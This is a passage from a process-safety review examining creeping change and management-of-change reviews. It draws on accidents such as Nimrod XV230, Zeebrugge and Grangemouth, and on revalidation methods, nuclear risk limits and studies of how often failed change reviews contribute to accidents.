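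The organisation responsible for the aircraft had also been changing. A chapter of the review, *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, lists ten ways the ministry weakened its system for keeping aircraft safe. It abolished the post of Chief Engineer of the RAF, stopped full airworthiness audits and removed a senior level from the chain of delegated responsibility. Some other steps look minor, such as having a less senior officer chair a committee. Over the same years, the logistics organisation had to cut its costs by 20%, and the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan increased the demands on the fleet. In 1998 a review team had warned that shrinking resources and growing demands threatened safety. At a meeting that September, its concerns were dismissed as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment".

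The ministry also kept the aircraft flying longer than planned because the replacement was years late. Without those delays, XV230 would probably have been out of service by September 2006. Each extension kept an old design in use, much as repeated renewals keep a temporary clamp in place.

Haddon-Cave (2013), in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, arranged these events into seven steps over 30 years, ending with "the inevitable happened". This makes the outcome seem more predictable than it was. JPT cites Vaughan's observation that investigators find poorly communicated changes and outdated drawings in successful engineering projects as well as failed ones. If so, a long list of changes before an accident is weak evidence that the changes caused it. The fire itself is easier to explain because engineers can check the physical sequence of the overflow,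 the gaps in the panels and the hot duct.

### A ferry and a refinery

*Learning from creeping changes* (Gyenes, 2020) examines two further accidents. The ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized just outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge on 6 March 1987, killing 193 people. It had sailed with its bow doors open, and water flooded the car deck. The deck had no dividing bulkheads, because they would have slowed loading, so the water ran to one side and made the ship unstable.

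The assistant bosun, who was supposed to close the doors, was asleep. The bosun was on deck but did not think it was his job to check them, and the captain assumed that somebody had closed them. On the first ferries of this type, the doors lifted like a visor, so the captain could see from the bridge whether they were open. In a later design, the doors opened sideways and the captain could not see them from there. Gyenes notes that this change never had a management of change review. Ships had left harbour with their doors open before, and several captains had asked for indicator lights, but managers ignored the requests. The ship also had three crews and five sets of officers, so duties varied between voyages.

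The change of door is the most convincing part of this account, because it removed an independent check where the crew's duties were unclear. But the change came between generations of ships, so a review that covered only modifications to the Herald would not have considered it. Other items on the list fit less well. The missing bulkheads were a long-standing feature of such ferries, as Gyenes partly concedes, and the sale of the company a few months earlier has no clear link to the open doors. Creeping change is not a useful explanation if it includes every background weakness.

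The other accident was a fire at BP's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland on 10 June 2000. A pipe connection broke while operators were restarting a catalytic cracker, a unit that turns heavy oil into lighter products. The escaping vapour ignited, but nobody was hurt. Gyenes traces the break to three conditions that arose decades apart. In the 1950s, fitters had installed a tee-piece incorrectly and covered it with insulation. Some time before 1986, the refinery removed a valve nearby, which left the pipework without enough support. From 1996 the unit ran unreliably, so operators stopped and started it more often. In the 11 weeks before the fire, they tried to start it 19 times and succeeded seven times.

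Each start-up stressed the pipe, and the repeated stress eventually broke it through fatigue. For a welded steel joint, the number of stress cycles before failure is roughly proportional to 1/*S*³, where *S* is the size of the stress. If the plant starts up *f* times a year, the joint's life in years is therefore roughly

*T* = *K*/(*f S*³),

where *K* depends on the joint. Suppose that poor support raises the stress by half and that start-ups become three times as frequent (both figures are illustrative). The stress alone shortens the joint's life by a factor of about 3.4, and together they shorten it by a factor of about ten, from 50 years to five. Neither the engineers who removed the valve nor the operators who restarted the unit would have seen the combined effect.

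No single start-up was a change that anyone could have reviewed. Gyenes suggests tracking how often the plant places demands on critical equipment, which would have shown the increase. But engineers would have needed to know the condition of the joint to judge how many start-ups were too many. BP revised the unit's safety report in 1997–98, while the unit was running badly, and concluded that the controls were adequate to prevent a major accident. The plant drawings did not show the fault in the tee-piece, so a team working from them would have had to remove the insulation to find it.

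## Periodic reviews and limits on total change

A change review starts when somebody submits a request, so it can't find changes that nobody reported. Reviewers also seldom look back at modifications that other people approved years earlier. Companies and regulators try to catch both kinds of change by examining the whole plant periodically. American nuclear regulators also limit how much risk a change may add.

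### Revalidating the hazard analysis

OSHA requires employers to update and revalidate each process hazard analysis at least every five years, so that it is "consistent with the current process". The team doing this must have expertise in engineering and operations, and must include an employee who knows the process and someone who knows the method of analysis. Read literally, the duty is to keep the analysis accurate, so a team could fulfil it by correctly describing a plant that had become more dangerous. The employer would then have to resolve any recommendations the team made.

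OSHA lets employers decide how to revalidate a process hazard analysis (PHA). In *Best Practices for PHA Revalidations*, Bridges, Tew and Massello (2018) describe the method they use as consultants. Before the team meets, its leader collects the previous study, the change reviews and incident reports since then, and the status of earlier recommendations. The Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Guidelines for Revalidating a Process Hazard Analysis* (2023) adds maintenance records, audit results and organisational changes that never went through change review.

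The team works out how each change alters the causes, consequences and safeguards recorded for that part of the plant. It then considers the changes together, because they may combine to create a hazard that was not credible when reviewers looked at any one of them. For each incident, the team checks whether it was foreseen in the previous study and whether the safeguards worked.

Bridges and colleagues treat every recommendation that the company has carried out as a change. If there is no record of a change review for it, the team has to review it as an uncontrolled change. At Geismar, this rule would have given the 2011 team a reason to go and look at the valves, because the lock had no change review.

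#### Updating or starting again

The team can update the old study, redo it from the beginning, or redo some parts and update the rest. CCPS bases the choice on whether the requirements for such studies have changed significantly, whether the old study was deficient, and whether there have been too many changes or operating experience has revealed something significant.

Bridges and colleagues judge the old study with a checklist that covers the leader's competence, the make-up of the team (including whether it had an operator with recent hands-on experience), the suitability of the method and the quality of the records. One "no" usually means the study should be redone, though they accept that two is sometimes a more sensible threshold. If the old study is sound but has a gap, such as an unexamined mode of operation, the team can fill the gap and keep the rest.

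Updating a study is quicker than redoing it. Bridges and colleagues estimate that an update takes about two-thirds as long as the original study, or about a tenth as long if the company has amended the study after every change, a practice they call "evergreen". They think only companies with mature systems and little staff turnover can manage this. The five-yearly team also still has work to do, because the people who made each amendment had considered only their own change.

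The main weakness of an update is that it starts from the old text. Bridges and colleagues estimate that the scribe reduces about 10,000 words of discussion on a complex accident scenario to about 100 words of record, so the next team receives the conclusion with few of the reasons for it. At Texas City, for example, a team only updating the study would have had little reason to question the earlier conclusion that the tower could not overfill, unless someone had modified the level instruments or reported them faulty.

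Suppose each update re-examines the fifth of the plant where changes have occurred, and the team finds half of the old omissions there (both figures are invented). Each update then removes a tenth of the remaining omissions, so 73% are left after three updates, or 15 years. A single redo with the same success rate would leave 50%. If the changes keep happening in the same part of the plant, the updates remove even fewer. CCPS lists the time since the last redo among the factors to consider, and a company could reasonably set a maximum for it.

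#### Changes with no record

The revalidation flowchart from Process Improvement Institute (2019), the consultants' firm, has the team compare drawings and operating procedures and look for undocumented changes. The comparison reveals modifications that somebody drew but never sent for review. If a modification is also missing from the drawings, the team has to walk round the plant or rely on somebody's memory to find it. Even a walk would have missed the badly fitted tee-piece at Grangemouth, which was under insulation.

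Changes in working practices leave even fewer records. A revalidation team at Clairton could have learned about washing valve seats from the people who did it, but probably not from any drawing. Bridges and colleagues require the unit operator to be on the team. If the operator is absent, the team must find an equivalent substitute or stop the meeting. This rule is probably a revalidation's best protection against missing unrecorded changes, provided the operator feels free to describe what people really do.

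### The creeping-change study

A British inspection programme on ageing offshore installations, which HSE reported on in 2014, found that the industry had insufficient systems for dealing with creeping change. The Energy Institute, a professional body for the energy industry, then commissioned the Health and Safety Laboratory to develop a method for finding it. *Development of a Creeping Change HAZID Methodology* (Goff and Holroyd, 2017) describes this method. A HAZID, or hazard identification, is a workshop in which a team uses keywords to think of possible hazards.

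A creeping-change study uses keywords to help people recall what has changed in equipment and infrastructure, the process, the workforce and organisation, and ageing. The developers found that a keyword was enough for some subjects but others needed an open question. Some prompts apply to the whole site and others to a particular piece of equipment.

The team is larger than usual and includes engineers from several disciplines, managers, operators and maintenance staff. Everyone gets the keywords, while the leaders keep further prompts in reserve. For each problem, the scribe records the change, its possible consequences, the safeguards, and an action with a priority, an owner and a deadline. Goff and Holroyd recommend appointing a chair with no direct involvement in the site and assuring the team of confidentiality, because an operator may have to describe a bad practice in front of the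 manager who allowed it.

The workshop is a screening exercise, and the team leaves difficult problems for later study. According to the Energy Institute's *Guidance on applying a creeping change hazard identification (CCHAZID) methodology* (2017), one day is usually suitable for the workshop, whereas updating a HAZOP typically takes days or weeks. The institute intends the workshop to complement the longer studies.

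#### Trials at Centrica

The developers tried the method at three sites owned by the energy company Centrica. At a gas-fired power station, the team spent half a day on the whole site and half a day on the steam dump, an ageing system that operators now used more often than its designers had intended. The team spent a day on one module at an onshore gas terminal, and a day on the entire site at an offshore gas storage facility.

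The problems they found included a study that had stalled when the person doing it moved to another post, difficulty keeping diagrams up to date, and a lack of rules for overriding automatic shutdowns. Most offshore workers could not attend the third workshop. One who joined for the afternoon contributed much that only someone with front-line experience could have known.

In the first two trials, the team ranked the problems by multiplying scores for consequence and frequency. The developers then dropped the scores because they added little, and kept only a high, medium or low priority for each action. This seems sensible for a one-day workshop, but the study therefore produces a list of things to fix and no estimate of how far the plant's total risk has risen.

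The gas terminal provides the most useful evidence because its HAZOP had recently been updated. The workshop found fewer problems there than at the other sites, but those it did find came from changes the company had made to solve other problems. This suggests that the workshop can find problems a HAZOP update misses, although the result covers only one module at one site and was reported by the developers themselves.

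#### A later version at E.ON

*Creeping Change Hazard Identification (CCHAZID) for Managing Major Accident Hazards* (Holroyd, Chambers and colleagues, 2025) describes a further trial by HSE and the energy company E.ON. E.ON chose the site based on how many modifications it had, its incidents and hazards, and the opinions of local staff. Because one team often runs several small sites, the company used separate prompts for the organisation and the site. The site prompts covered whether leaks were increasing, what proportion of alarms people ignored, and whether changes had become concentrated in one system.

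For each change in the previous five years, the team asked how the company had managed it. If the change had gone through change review, they normally did not discuss it further. Otherwise, they recorded the worst event it could lead to and rated the likelihood of harm to people, finances and the environment as high, medium or low. They used the ratings to decide which actions were most urgent.

One example, which came to light in a single conversation, was a heat detector that workers had moved further from a boiler because the boiler's normal heat kept setting it off. The manufacturer had advised on the new position, but nobody had formally reviewed the change. The team gave it a high rating for both people and finances because the detector might now miss a real fire. They called for a new fire risk assessment and an independent assessment of whether the detector would work in its new position.

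Setting reviewed changes aside saves time, and E.ON justifies it by auditing its change process periodically. But this excludes much of the problem, because reviewed changes can interact, as Goff and colleagues had warned. The prompt about concentrations of change partly makes up for this. The team noticed that a waste heat boiler had undergone many changes, all of them reviewed, and asked for a revalidation of its HAZOP. A team using this prompt would not have picked up two reviewed changes in different systems, such as those to the refuelling equipment and the hot duct on the Nimrod.

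E.ON chose five years because people could probably remember that far back and few had left. Slow drift may look minor over such a period. If the sulphur at Richmond had risen steadily, it would have gone up by only about 12% in five years, compared with nearly 85% over 28 years. To show such drift, a site can plot its measurements back to the original design values before the workshop, so that the team doesn't have to rely on memory. E.ON plans to repeat the study every five years and to send managers and operators at high-risk sites an annual questionnaire, which could trigger an earlier study.

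### Safety reports and offshore safety cases

Some operators must also justify the safety of the whole site to a regulator. In the European Union, the Seveso III directive requires sites with the largest quantities of dangerous substances to produce a safety report and review it at least every five years. They must also review it after a major accident, or when new facts or technical knowledge justify a review. British offshore operators must thoroughly review their safety cases at least every five years and send the regulator a summary. A revision that materially changes the safety case cannot take effect until the regulator accepts it.

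These reviews cover the whole installation, so in principle they can find a dangerous combination of changes however slowly it arose. But they often rely on the operator's own records, and the 1997–98 revision at Grangemouth missed the real condition of the unit. *Key lessons from incidents relating to creeping changes* (IChemE Safety Centre, 2019) adds that the company had investigated why the unit ran badly, but never implemented the findings or communicated them properly. In the two years before the fire, pipework vibrated on several occasions and nobody reported or investigated it. The next five-yearly revision would have come too late, and the people preparing it would have had no reports of the vibration.

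The IChemE Safety Centre, part of the Institution of Chemical Engineers, advises companies to review and update the safety report constantly. That would shorten the delay, but an author who revises one chapter at a time may never reread the whole argument, and can leave the old conclusion in place after several of the facts supporting it have changed.

Regulators differ on whether several small changes can together require a new submission. Seveso III requires operators to update the safety report for a significant modification, but it does not explicitly cover a series of small ones. An operator could therefore judge each change insignificant and send the regulator nothing until the next periodic review. Australia's offshore rule closes this gap by covering cumulative increases in risk, but the operator still has to keep a running total, which will omit any change that nobody recorded.

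### The American nuclear rules

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses each reactor on the basis of a detailed safety analysis. Regulation 10 CFR 50.59 allows the operator to change the plant or its procedures without prior approval unless the change meets any of eight criteria. One criterion is "more than a minimal increase" in the frequency of an accident that the safety analysis already covers. Similar criteria apply to the likelihood of equipment malfunctions and to the consequences of accidents and malfunctions. The operator also needs approval if the change makes a new type of accident possible.

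The regulation does not define "minimal". For consequences, industry guidance that the NRC endorses limits the increase to 10% of the gap between the currently calculated radiation dose and the regulatory limit. If the limit is 25 rem (a unit of dose) and the calculated dose is 15, a change may add 1 rem. The comparison is rolling, so the next change starts from 16 and may add 0.9. The limit stays fixed and the dose can never reach it in this way, but seven such changes would use up about half of the original gap without anyone asking the NRC.

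Operators have relied largely on engineering judgement to assess frequencies. NRC's *Executive Order 14300* (2026), a presentation for a public meeting in August, describes a proposed rule that would let them use calculated risk to show that an increase in accident frequency or malfunction likelihood is no more than minimal. The agency expected to publish the final rule in December 2026. NRC (2026) has also endorsed an alternative to the eight criteria for newer types of plant whose licences depend more heavily on a risk model.

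#### Numerical limits on risk

When a change does need approval, the operator can support the request with a probabilistic risk assessment, which models the sequences of failures that could lead to an accident and estimates how often each would happen. The NRC's current guide, *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (Regulatory Guide 1.174, 2018), uses two measures. Core damage frequency is the estimated frequency of severe damage to the reactor core. Large early release frequency is the estimated frequency of a rapid release of radioactive material before measures to protect people nearby have taken effect.

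| Added core damage frequency, per reactor-year | Added large early release frequency, per reactor-year | NRC's normal response |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 10⁻⁶ | Less than 10⁻⁷ | Considers the request without requiring a calculation of the total |
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | Considers it only if the total is below 10⁻⁴ for core damage, or 10⁻⁵ for release |
| More than 10⁻⁵ | More than 10⁻⁶ | Does not consider it |

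Suppose an operator wants permission to keep a backup diesel generator out of service for longer during repairs. The plant's modeled core damage frequency is 4 × 10⁻⁵ a year, or once in 25,000 years, and the change would add 3 × 10⁻⁶. That increase falls in the middle band, so the new total must be below 10⁻⁴, which it is, at 4.3 × 10⁻⁵. If the change also adds 5 × 10⁻⁸ to the release frequency, that increase is in the lowest band, and the request meets both sets of limits.

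Twenty requests of the same size would raise the core damage frequency to 10⁻⁴, two and a half times its starting value, before the ceiling stopped the next one. The operator might also split the diesel request into four parts of 0.75 × 10⁻⁶. Each part would fall in the lowest band, where the NRC does not require a total.

To help prevent this, the NRC expects the decision process to track the cumulative effect of changes, including those that reduce risk, and the risk model to reflect earlier changes to the licence. If there are signs that the total may be considerably above 10⁻⁴, the operator should look for ways to reduce it, even when the proposed increase is very small. The bands set no other limit on the sum of approved increases, so a plant that starts well below this ceiling can lose much of its margin.

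An operator can also submit several changes together and ask the NRC to judge the net result. A change that adds 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ would normally be too large, but together with an improvement of 8 × 10⁻⁶ it adds only 4 × 10⁻⁶. However, the operator has to quantify each part of a package that contains an increase, and the package should not raise the risk from accident sequences that are already significant. The operator also may not offset added risk from a fairly likely event, such as a burst steam generator tube, by reducing the risk from an unlikely one, such as an earthquake. Anyone who later modifies one part of an approved package has to show whether the rest is still acceptable. Otherwise, an operator could win approval for the package and then remove the improvement.

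The NRC calls the numerical boundaries indicative because the results depend on the model's assumptions and approximations. It also requires each change to preserve sufficient safety margins and defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection that don't all depend on the same thing. These requirements give some protection against accidents the model leaves out, which numerical limits can't cover.

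### Why chemical plants rarely have such a risk model

American law doesn't require chemical companies to calculate their total risk. OSHA asks only for a "qualitative evaluation" of the possible effects on employees if safeguards fail, and CCPS describes hazard analysis as normally qualitative, with numbers used occasionally. The frequency bands that many companies use are too broad to show small increases.

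The difference has practical causes. Reactor operators can concentrate on a few outcomes, mainly core damage, and they have an agreed technical standard for their models. A chemical site may have dozens of possible fires, explosions and toxic releases, with equipment unlike that of any other site. If it makes products in batches, the process itself may change several times a year. A full model would be expensive to build, and its results, however precise, would no longer describe the actual plant if the company failed to update it after each change.

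A company could still apply a limit to its worst accidents. Many companies already use layer of protection analysis, a simplified calculation that multiplies the frequency of an initiating failure by the chance that each independent safeguard fails. If a site recorded the results for its ten worst accidents and recalculated them whenever a change affected one of the safeguards, it would catch three successive reductions in testing on the same tank, at a small fraction of the cost of a nuclear model. But it would miss an accident outside the ten, or a safeguard that had deteriorated unnoticed.

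### Comparing the four approaches

| Approach | What starts the review | What the team compares the plant with | Can it find unrecorded changes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revalidation | The calendar, at least every five years | The previous hazard analysis | Sometimes, from drawings, site visits and operators |
| Creeping-change study | A schedule, or signs of accumulating change | The team's memory of the plant, usually with its drawings | Yes, if somebody present knows of them and speaks |
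| Safety report or safety case review | The calendar, a significant change or new knowledge | The previous report or accepted safety case | Only if the authors check the actual plant |
| Nuclear change rules | A proposed change | The current safety analysis or risk model, with fixed ceilings | No, unless another programme finds them |

Only the nuclear rules set a numerical limit on total change, and they depend on somebody proposing the change. The creeping-change study is best suited to finding changes that nobody proposed, but it has no limit at which the team must stop the plant or demand a full study. A company could therefore get more from these methods by using them in sequence. It could hold the creeping-change workshop a few months before revalidation, add the findings to the list of recorded changes, and then compare the whole list with the last full study instead of the last update.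 Goff and Holroyd report that one of the Centrica sites intended to feed the workshop's findings into its next review of process hazards.

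## Evidence on how well change review works

It is hard to find out how often change reviews prevent harm. Published estimates of the share of accidents that involve a failed or missing review range from 0.4% to 80%, and most of that spread seems to come from differences in how people chose and counted the accidents.

### Counting accidents

The lowest figure comes from eMARS, the European Commission's database of major accidents. *Practical experience with Management of Change* (Laughland, 2018) describes how ABB Consulting searched 891 reports covering 1979 to August 2017. The consultants tried a wide range of search words and read more than 100 entries. They found only four that explicitly concerned change review, and in all four nobody had reviewed the change. In one case, an electrician died after many unreviewed changes to a process that used oxygen.

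Laughland found such a low number hard to believe and thought the reports were generally very poor. That seems right, because a report about a badly altered pipe counts only if its author mentioned change review.

The database also leaves out most accidents. According to slides from a Joint Research Centre (2018) exercise, the Netherlands had investigated 330 accidental releases at major-hazard sites since 2004, and only around 10% were serious enough to report to eMARS. The French database ARIA is much broader. It contains more than 46,000 accidents and incidents and grows by about 1,200 a year. Its analysts have described many accidents that followed changes but have not calculated what share of the total these represent.

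Piong, Chin and colleagues (2017), in *The Contribution of Management of Change to Process Safety Accident*, studied 630 accidents from 1990 to 2015. Their abstract lists ARIA as a source, but their methods section lists a German database in its place, alongside American, European and Japanese ones. They identified which parts of process safety management, such as training or hazard analysis, had failed in each accident, and recorded 1,633 failures. Change review accounted for 149 of these, or 9.1%. They also describe this as 9.1% of accidents, but that is a mistake because one accident could involve several failures. If the 149 failures each came from a different accident, change review failed in about 24% of accidents.

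Of the 149 failures, 68 involved planned changes to equipment or operation, 46 involved changes made after a breakdown and 15 involved temporary changes. Only eight involved organisational changes, but investigators may look at these less closely, so the low count doesn't show that reorganisations are safe.

Several people have analysed the CSB's investigations, which are far more detailed than database entries. Baybutt (2016), in *Process Safety Incidents*, found that process changes were an issue in 34% of 68 investigations. The figure was 39% for the 28 accidents at processes covered by OSHA's standard, which implies 30% for the other 40. This gap is small enough to be chance, and at covered plants investigators can compare the company's conduct with a written duty, so the gap doesn't show that the standard makes things worse.

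The result also depends on how many causes the analyst records. Baybutt found an average of five issues per accident and counted them all. *Determination of Common Root Causes of 300+ Global Incidents* (Patel, 2024), a student project at Purdue University, covered 331 incidents, including 101 investigated by the CSB. It kept only the two most important causes of each incident, and change review was not among the most common causes.

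*Factors contributing to US chemical plant process safety incidents* (Wang, Henriksen and colleagues, 2021) used CSB investigations and companies' internal reports on 79 incidents. Change review is not on its list of the nine most significant factors. This is weak evidence that change review was rarely a factor, because the paper gave points only to the top five factors in each of three overlapping severity groups, so a factor that came sixth in every group would have scored nothing.

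*From Reports to Insights* (Al-Douri, Farmer and colleagues, 2026), the most recent of these studies, covers 81 accidental releases between March 2020 and January 2025. It assigns each accident one primary factor, and secondary factors where possible. Equipment integrity was the primary factor in 22 cases, human and organisational factors in 19, and operating procedures in 11, which leaves 29 for the other 15 factors, including change review. However, the CSB had summarised these accidents without fully investigating them, and a short summary may not mention whether anyone had reviewed a change.

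| Study | Accidents | Causes counted | Share involving change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laughland | 891 in eMARS, 1979–2017 | Explicit mentions of change review | 0.4% |
| Piong and colleagues | 630 in several countries, 1990–2015 | All that applied | Up to 24% |
| Baybutt | 68 CSB investigations | All that applied | 34% |
| Patel | 331 worldwide | The two most important | Not among the most common |
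| Wang and colleagues | 79 at US chemical plants, 2010–2020 | All, but ranked only by top fives | Not in the top nine |
| Al-Douri and colleagues | 81 in the US, 2020–2025 | One primary, plus any secondary | Not among the leading factors |

The 80% figure has no known basis. *Why Sometimes May be Neglected Management of Change?* (Gambetti, Casalli and Chisari, 2013) attributes it to "a study" without identifying it, and Piong and colleagues cite that article for the figure. Baybutt's 34% is probably the most useful number here, because the investigations were thorough and the analysis did not discard secondary causes. However, a better review would not necessarily have prevented an accident in which a process change was an issue.

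### Why accident counts can't give a success rate

A plant manager would like to know how likely a change is to cause an accident if nobody reviews it properly. The studies measure something else, the chance that a review had failed given that an accident happened. Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(accident | failed review) = P(failed review | accident) × P(accident) / P(failed review).

Nobody knows how often failed reviews lead to accidents, because nobody counts all the changes that plants make. Suppose that 24 of 100 accidents followed a failed review. If there were 2,400 failed reviews, one in 100 led to an accident. If there were 240,000, it was one in 10,000. The accident reports would be the same in both cases. They would also leave out the reviews that worked, since no inquiry would have recorded a reviewer's decision to reject the Flixborough bypass.

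The share can also change while change review stays the same. If better maintenance prevented 40 of the other 76 accidents, failed reviews would account for 24 of the remaining 60 accidents, or 40%. Piong and colleagues report that the share of accidents related to change review has not fallen in 20 years, but reviews could have improved a great deal in that time if other safety measures improved as fast.

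Accident counts are also hard to interpret because a change can take years to cause an accident, so this decade's accidents partly reflect reviews that failed in the last decade. CCPS's *Effects from Changes May Take Years to Appear* (2023) describes a tank explosion that killed four people at the Pembroke refinery in Wales in June 2011. More than ten years earlier, the refinery had started sending a waste stream to the tank without documenting the practice, and flammable liquid collected on top of the tank's normal contents. At Williams Geismar, the new valves took 12 years to cause an accident.

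Hindsight also makes the changes before an accident look more important than they may have been. To know whether an unreviewed change mattered, investigators would need to search just as hard for such changes at similar plants that had no accident. If a quarter of those plants also had a serious unreviewed change, the finding would mean much less. None of the studies in the table has such a comparison group.

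Investigators can also miss unreviewed changes. The CSB did not classify the valve washing at Clairton as one, so anyone using its report to count accidents caused by unreviewed changes would probably leave that accident out.

### Inspections and audits

Inspectors can visit plants that have not had an accident, which reduces this bias, but some remains because inspectors often go where there has been trouble. According to Laughland, 73% of inspections before OSHA began its refinery programme in 2007 followed an accident, a complaint or a referral. Under the programme, OSHA inspected refineries more systematically over four years and typically spent about 1,000 hours on each inspection.

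The inspectors issued 92 citations under the paragraph on change review, 9% of the total for process safety. The most common subject was mechanical integrity, with 198. The 9% share is not very informative, because the citations fall under 11 headings and an even split would give each about 9%.

OSHA's figures for chemical manufacturing are similar. Wang and colleagues counted 3,020 process safety citations between 2010 and August 2020, and 224 of them (7.4%) concerned change review. Change review ranked fifth, behind mechanical integrity, safety information, hazard analysis and operating procedures.

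Neither set of figures includes the number of changes that inspectors examined, so neither can be used to calculate how often companies broke the rule. Inspectors also find it easier to prove that a form is incomplete than that one is missing, because someone first has to discover the unrecorded change. The citations do show that failures were common enough for inspectors to keep finding them 15 years or more after the rule took effect.

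Auditors working for companies and insurers repeatedly describe the same weaknesses. Laughland's list from ABB's audits includes unclear definitions of a change, untrained users, no guidance on when to do a full hazard study, and poor tracking of unfinished actions. *Common Failures in Management of Change* (Clarke, 2019) draws on nearly 25 years of visiting plants for insurers. Clarke doubted that companies abused any other part of process safety management more often, except possibly work permits. Staff at one site had replaced a pump with a different type and did not think the change needed a review. At other sites, "temporary" hoses had been in place for months.

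These observers are experienced and their accounts agree, but they mostly audited the written procedure, including its forms, definitions and responsibilities. An auditor can do that without learning how many changes bypassed the procedure. At one British power station, ABB recommended that the company tour the plant and check its work orders to see whether staff were following the procedure. Laughland doesn't report what such a check found there or anywhere else.

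### Measuring performance directly

Checking completed work orders against the change register would show what share of changes bypass review, a figure that accident studies can't provide. An auditor takes a sample of the orders, decides which were changes, and looks for each one in the register. Gambetti and colleagues, who worked for the oil company Eni, list two measures based on this idea: the percentage of work orders that staff wrongly classified as replacements in kind, and the ratio of undocumented changes to changes that went through the system.

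Estimating how often changes bypass review takes a large sample of work orders. Gambetti and colleagues cite an estimate, again without a source, that 1,000 work orders contain 50 to 100 changes, of which five to ten are potentially high-risk. An auditor who reads 200 orders might find 15 changes. If three of them had no review, the bypass rate in the sample is 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 4% to 48%. Reading 1,000 orders and finding that 15 of 75 changes had no review would narrow the range to roughly 12% to 31%. That larger sample would still include only seven or eight high-risk changes, far too few to estimate their bypass rate separately.

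Work orders also miss any change that didn't generate one, such as the rising sulphur at Chevron Richmond. The auditor can partly correct for this by searching a second way, such as comparing the plant with its drawings. Suppose the auditor finds 60 changes through work orders and 40 through drawings, with 24 found both ways. If the two searches are independent, the total is about 60 × 40 / 24 = 100, although only 76 have been found. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. Neither search can find changes that left no trace in the work orders or the drawings, so the estimate is more likely to be too low than too high.

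A company can also record the share of modified units that have a problem at start-up because of the change, such as a valve fitted backwards or an operator who hasn't seen the new procedure. Most of these problems do no harm, and they happen often enough that a site could see within a year whether its reviews were improving. The measure is of little use for detecting slow faults, such as the one in the Flixborough bypass, which started up well and ran for two months before it failed.

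Most companies that measure change review seem to measure its paperwork. Clarke recommends counting emergency changes, overdue temporary changes and reviews awaiting close-out. Gyenes includes open change reviews on safety-critical equipment among the indicators that might have given warning of accidents such as the Grangemouth fire. These numbers are easy to collect, and a growing backlog is a real warning, but a shrinking backlog is ambiguous. Laughland mentions a company that reduced its incomplete change reviews from 120 to zero by 2007, which could mean that staff had finished the work or that they had only closed the forms. Williams closed its 2006 recommendation on the Geismar reboilers without protecting the reboiler that later burst.

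Gambetti and colleagues suggest a cheaper check whose result managers can't improve by closing forms. A company asks senior managers and everyday users of its change system whether the system is effective, then compares their answers. If 90% of the managers and 40% of the users say yes, the managers probably don't know how people get changes made.

### Missing reviews, poor reviews and combined effects

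Changes can cause an accident because nobody reviewed them, because somebody reviewed them badly, or because each was reviewed well but the reviews missed an effect that the changes had only in combination. Better screening helps catch changes that would otherwise go unreviewed, and more competent reviewers help prevent poor reviews, but neither would necessarily reveal a dangerous combination.

All four eMARS cases involved missing reviews. Of the 92 refinery citations, 39 were for failing to establish or implement a procedure for managing change, which can mean that the refinery had no procedure or did not use the one it had. The other 53 concerned the remaining duties, such as considering the effects on safety, training staff and updating documents. These figures roughly separate missing reviews from poor ones, but they cover only refineries and are more than 15 years old. The Joint Research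 Centre states that failure to identify a safety-relevant change is a primary cause of many accidents, but it gives no percentages.

The accident studies do not distinguish between missing, unused and inadequate change review procedures. Wang and colleagues code all three as a single factor, failure of change review. The newest study, by Al-Douri and colleagues, also has only one category.

None of these studies counts accidents that followed a series of sound reviews. This is only weak evidence that such accidents are rare, because the studies had no category in which an analyst could have recorded one. The case histories don't show whether they are rare either. Even Nimrod is not a clear example of such an accident, since Haddon-Cave regarded each of the modifications as flawed.

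An accident at a French oil depot in 2014 shows how hard it can be to classify such cases. Heavy rain collected on the floating roof of a petrol tank, and the roof began to sink. In the 1990s the operator had added two valves to the roof, with struts longer than the roof's own legs. When the roof was low, a strut touched the bottom of the tank and pushed its valve open, so petrol flowed out and the roof sank faster. The operator had also fitted automatic closures to the roof drain without checking whether the drain could still carry away enough water. Both changes had been poorly assessed, and each made the other's effects worse, so an analyst could reasonably classify the accident as either poor review or combined effects.

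A better study would list the changes that contributed to each accident, establish whether anyone reviewed each one, and judge the reviews on what the reviewers could have known at the time. It would then assess whether any one change would have caused the accident without the others. The CSB's full reports probably contain enough detail to do this for at least some accidents. Until someone does, the argument for guarding against combined effects rests mainly on calculations of how small risks add up and a few imperfect examples.

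### Review overload

Some people who inspect change procedures think too much review can be as harmful as too little. Clarke has seen companies build up huge backlogs because of a "well-intentioned but naïve" rule that every change needs a hazard and operability study. Staff then make small changes without telling anyone. Some companies had hundreds or thousands of open requests, many of which nobody intended to carry out.

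Laughland heard similar complaints in interviews. People disliked collecting signatures from several departments when they "just want to get the job done". Laughland suspects that companies add signatures to make up for the expertise they lose when experienced engineers leave. If so, the procedure gets slower while the people running it become less able to judge the changes.

Delays can grow suddenly. If requests arrive at random at an average rate of λ a week, and a single team can complete an average of μ a week in times that also vary at random, the average time from request to decision is

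*W* = 1/(μ − λ) weeks.

If a team can handle 20 requests a week, each request takes about two days on average when 16 arrive per week, one week when 19 arrive, and five weeks when the average reaches 19.8. One extra form or signature that slightly slows every review can therefore lengthen a tolerable wait so much that a supervisor will try to avoid it.

The usual response is to match the review to the change. Laughland suggests having a short form and a long one. Clarke also suggests varying the level of approval, and has found that a points system based on the hazards involved often works better than a fixed list of the studies each type of change needs.

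Tiered review is a good way to manage the workload, but it depends on sorting changes correctly at the start. At Geismar the reviewers decided that the new valves did not need a process hazard analysis, and a short form would have made that mistake easier. Suppose that a site makes 1,000 changes a year, of which 100 are high-risk, and gives eight hours of review to those it considers high-risk and a one-hour, short-form review to the rest. If it misjudges 10 of the 100, those 10 get one hour instead of eight. If an overloaded procedure instead leads staff to make a fifth of all changes without submitting them for review, about 20 high-risk changes get no review. Tiers are clearly better on these invented figures, but the comparison depends on how often reviewers misjudge high-risk changes and how often staff bypass review, which the site would have to measure for itself. Full reviews of a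 random 50 short-form changes would take only 400 hours, but more likely than not they would find none of the 10 mistakes. The site would do better to recheck the kinds of change where mistakes are most likely, such as anything near a relief valve.

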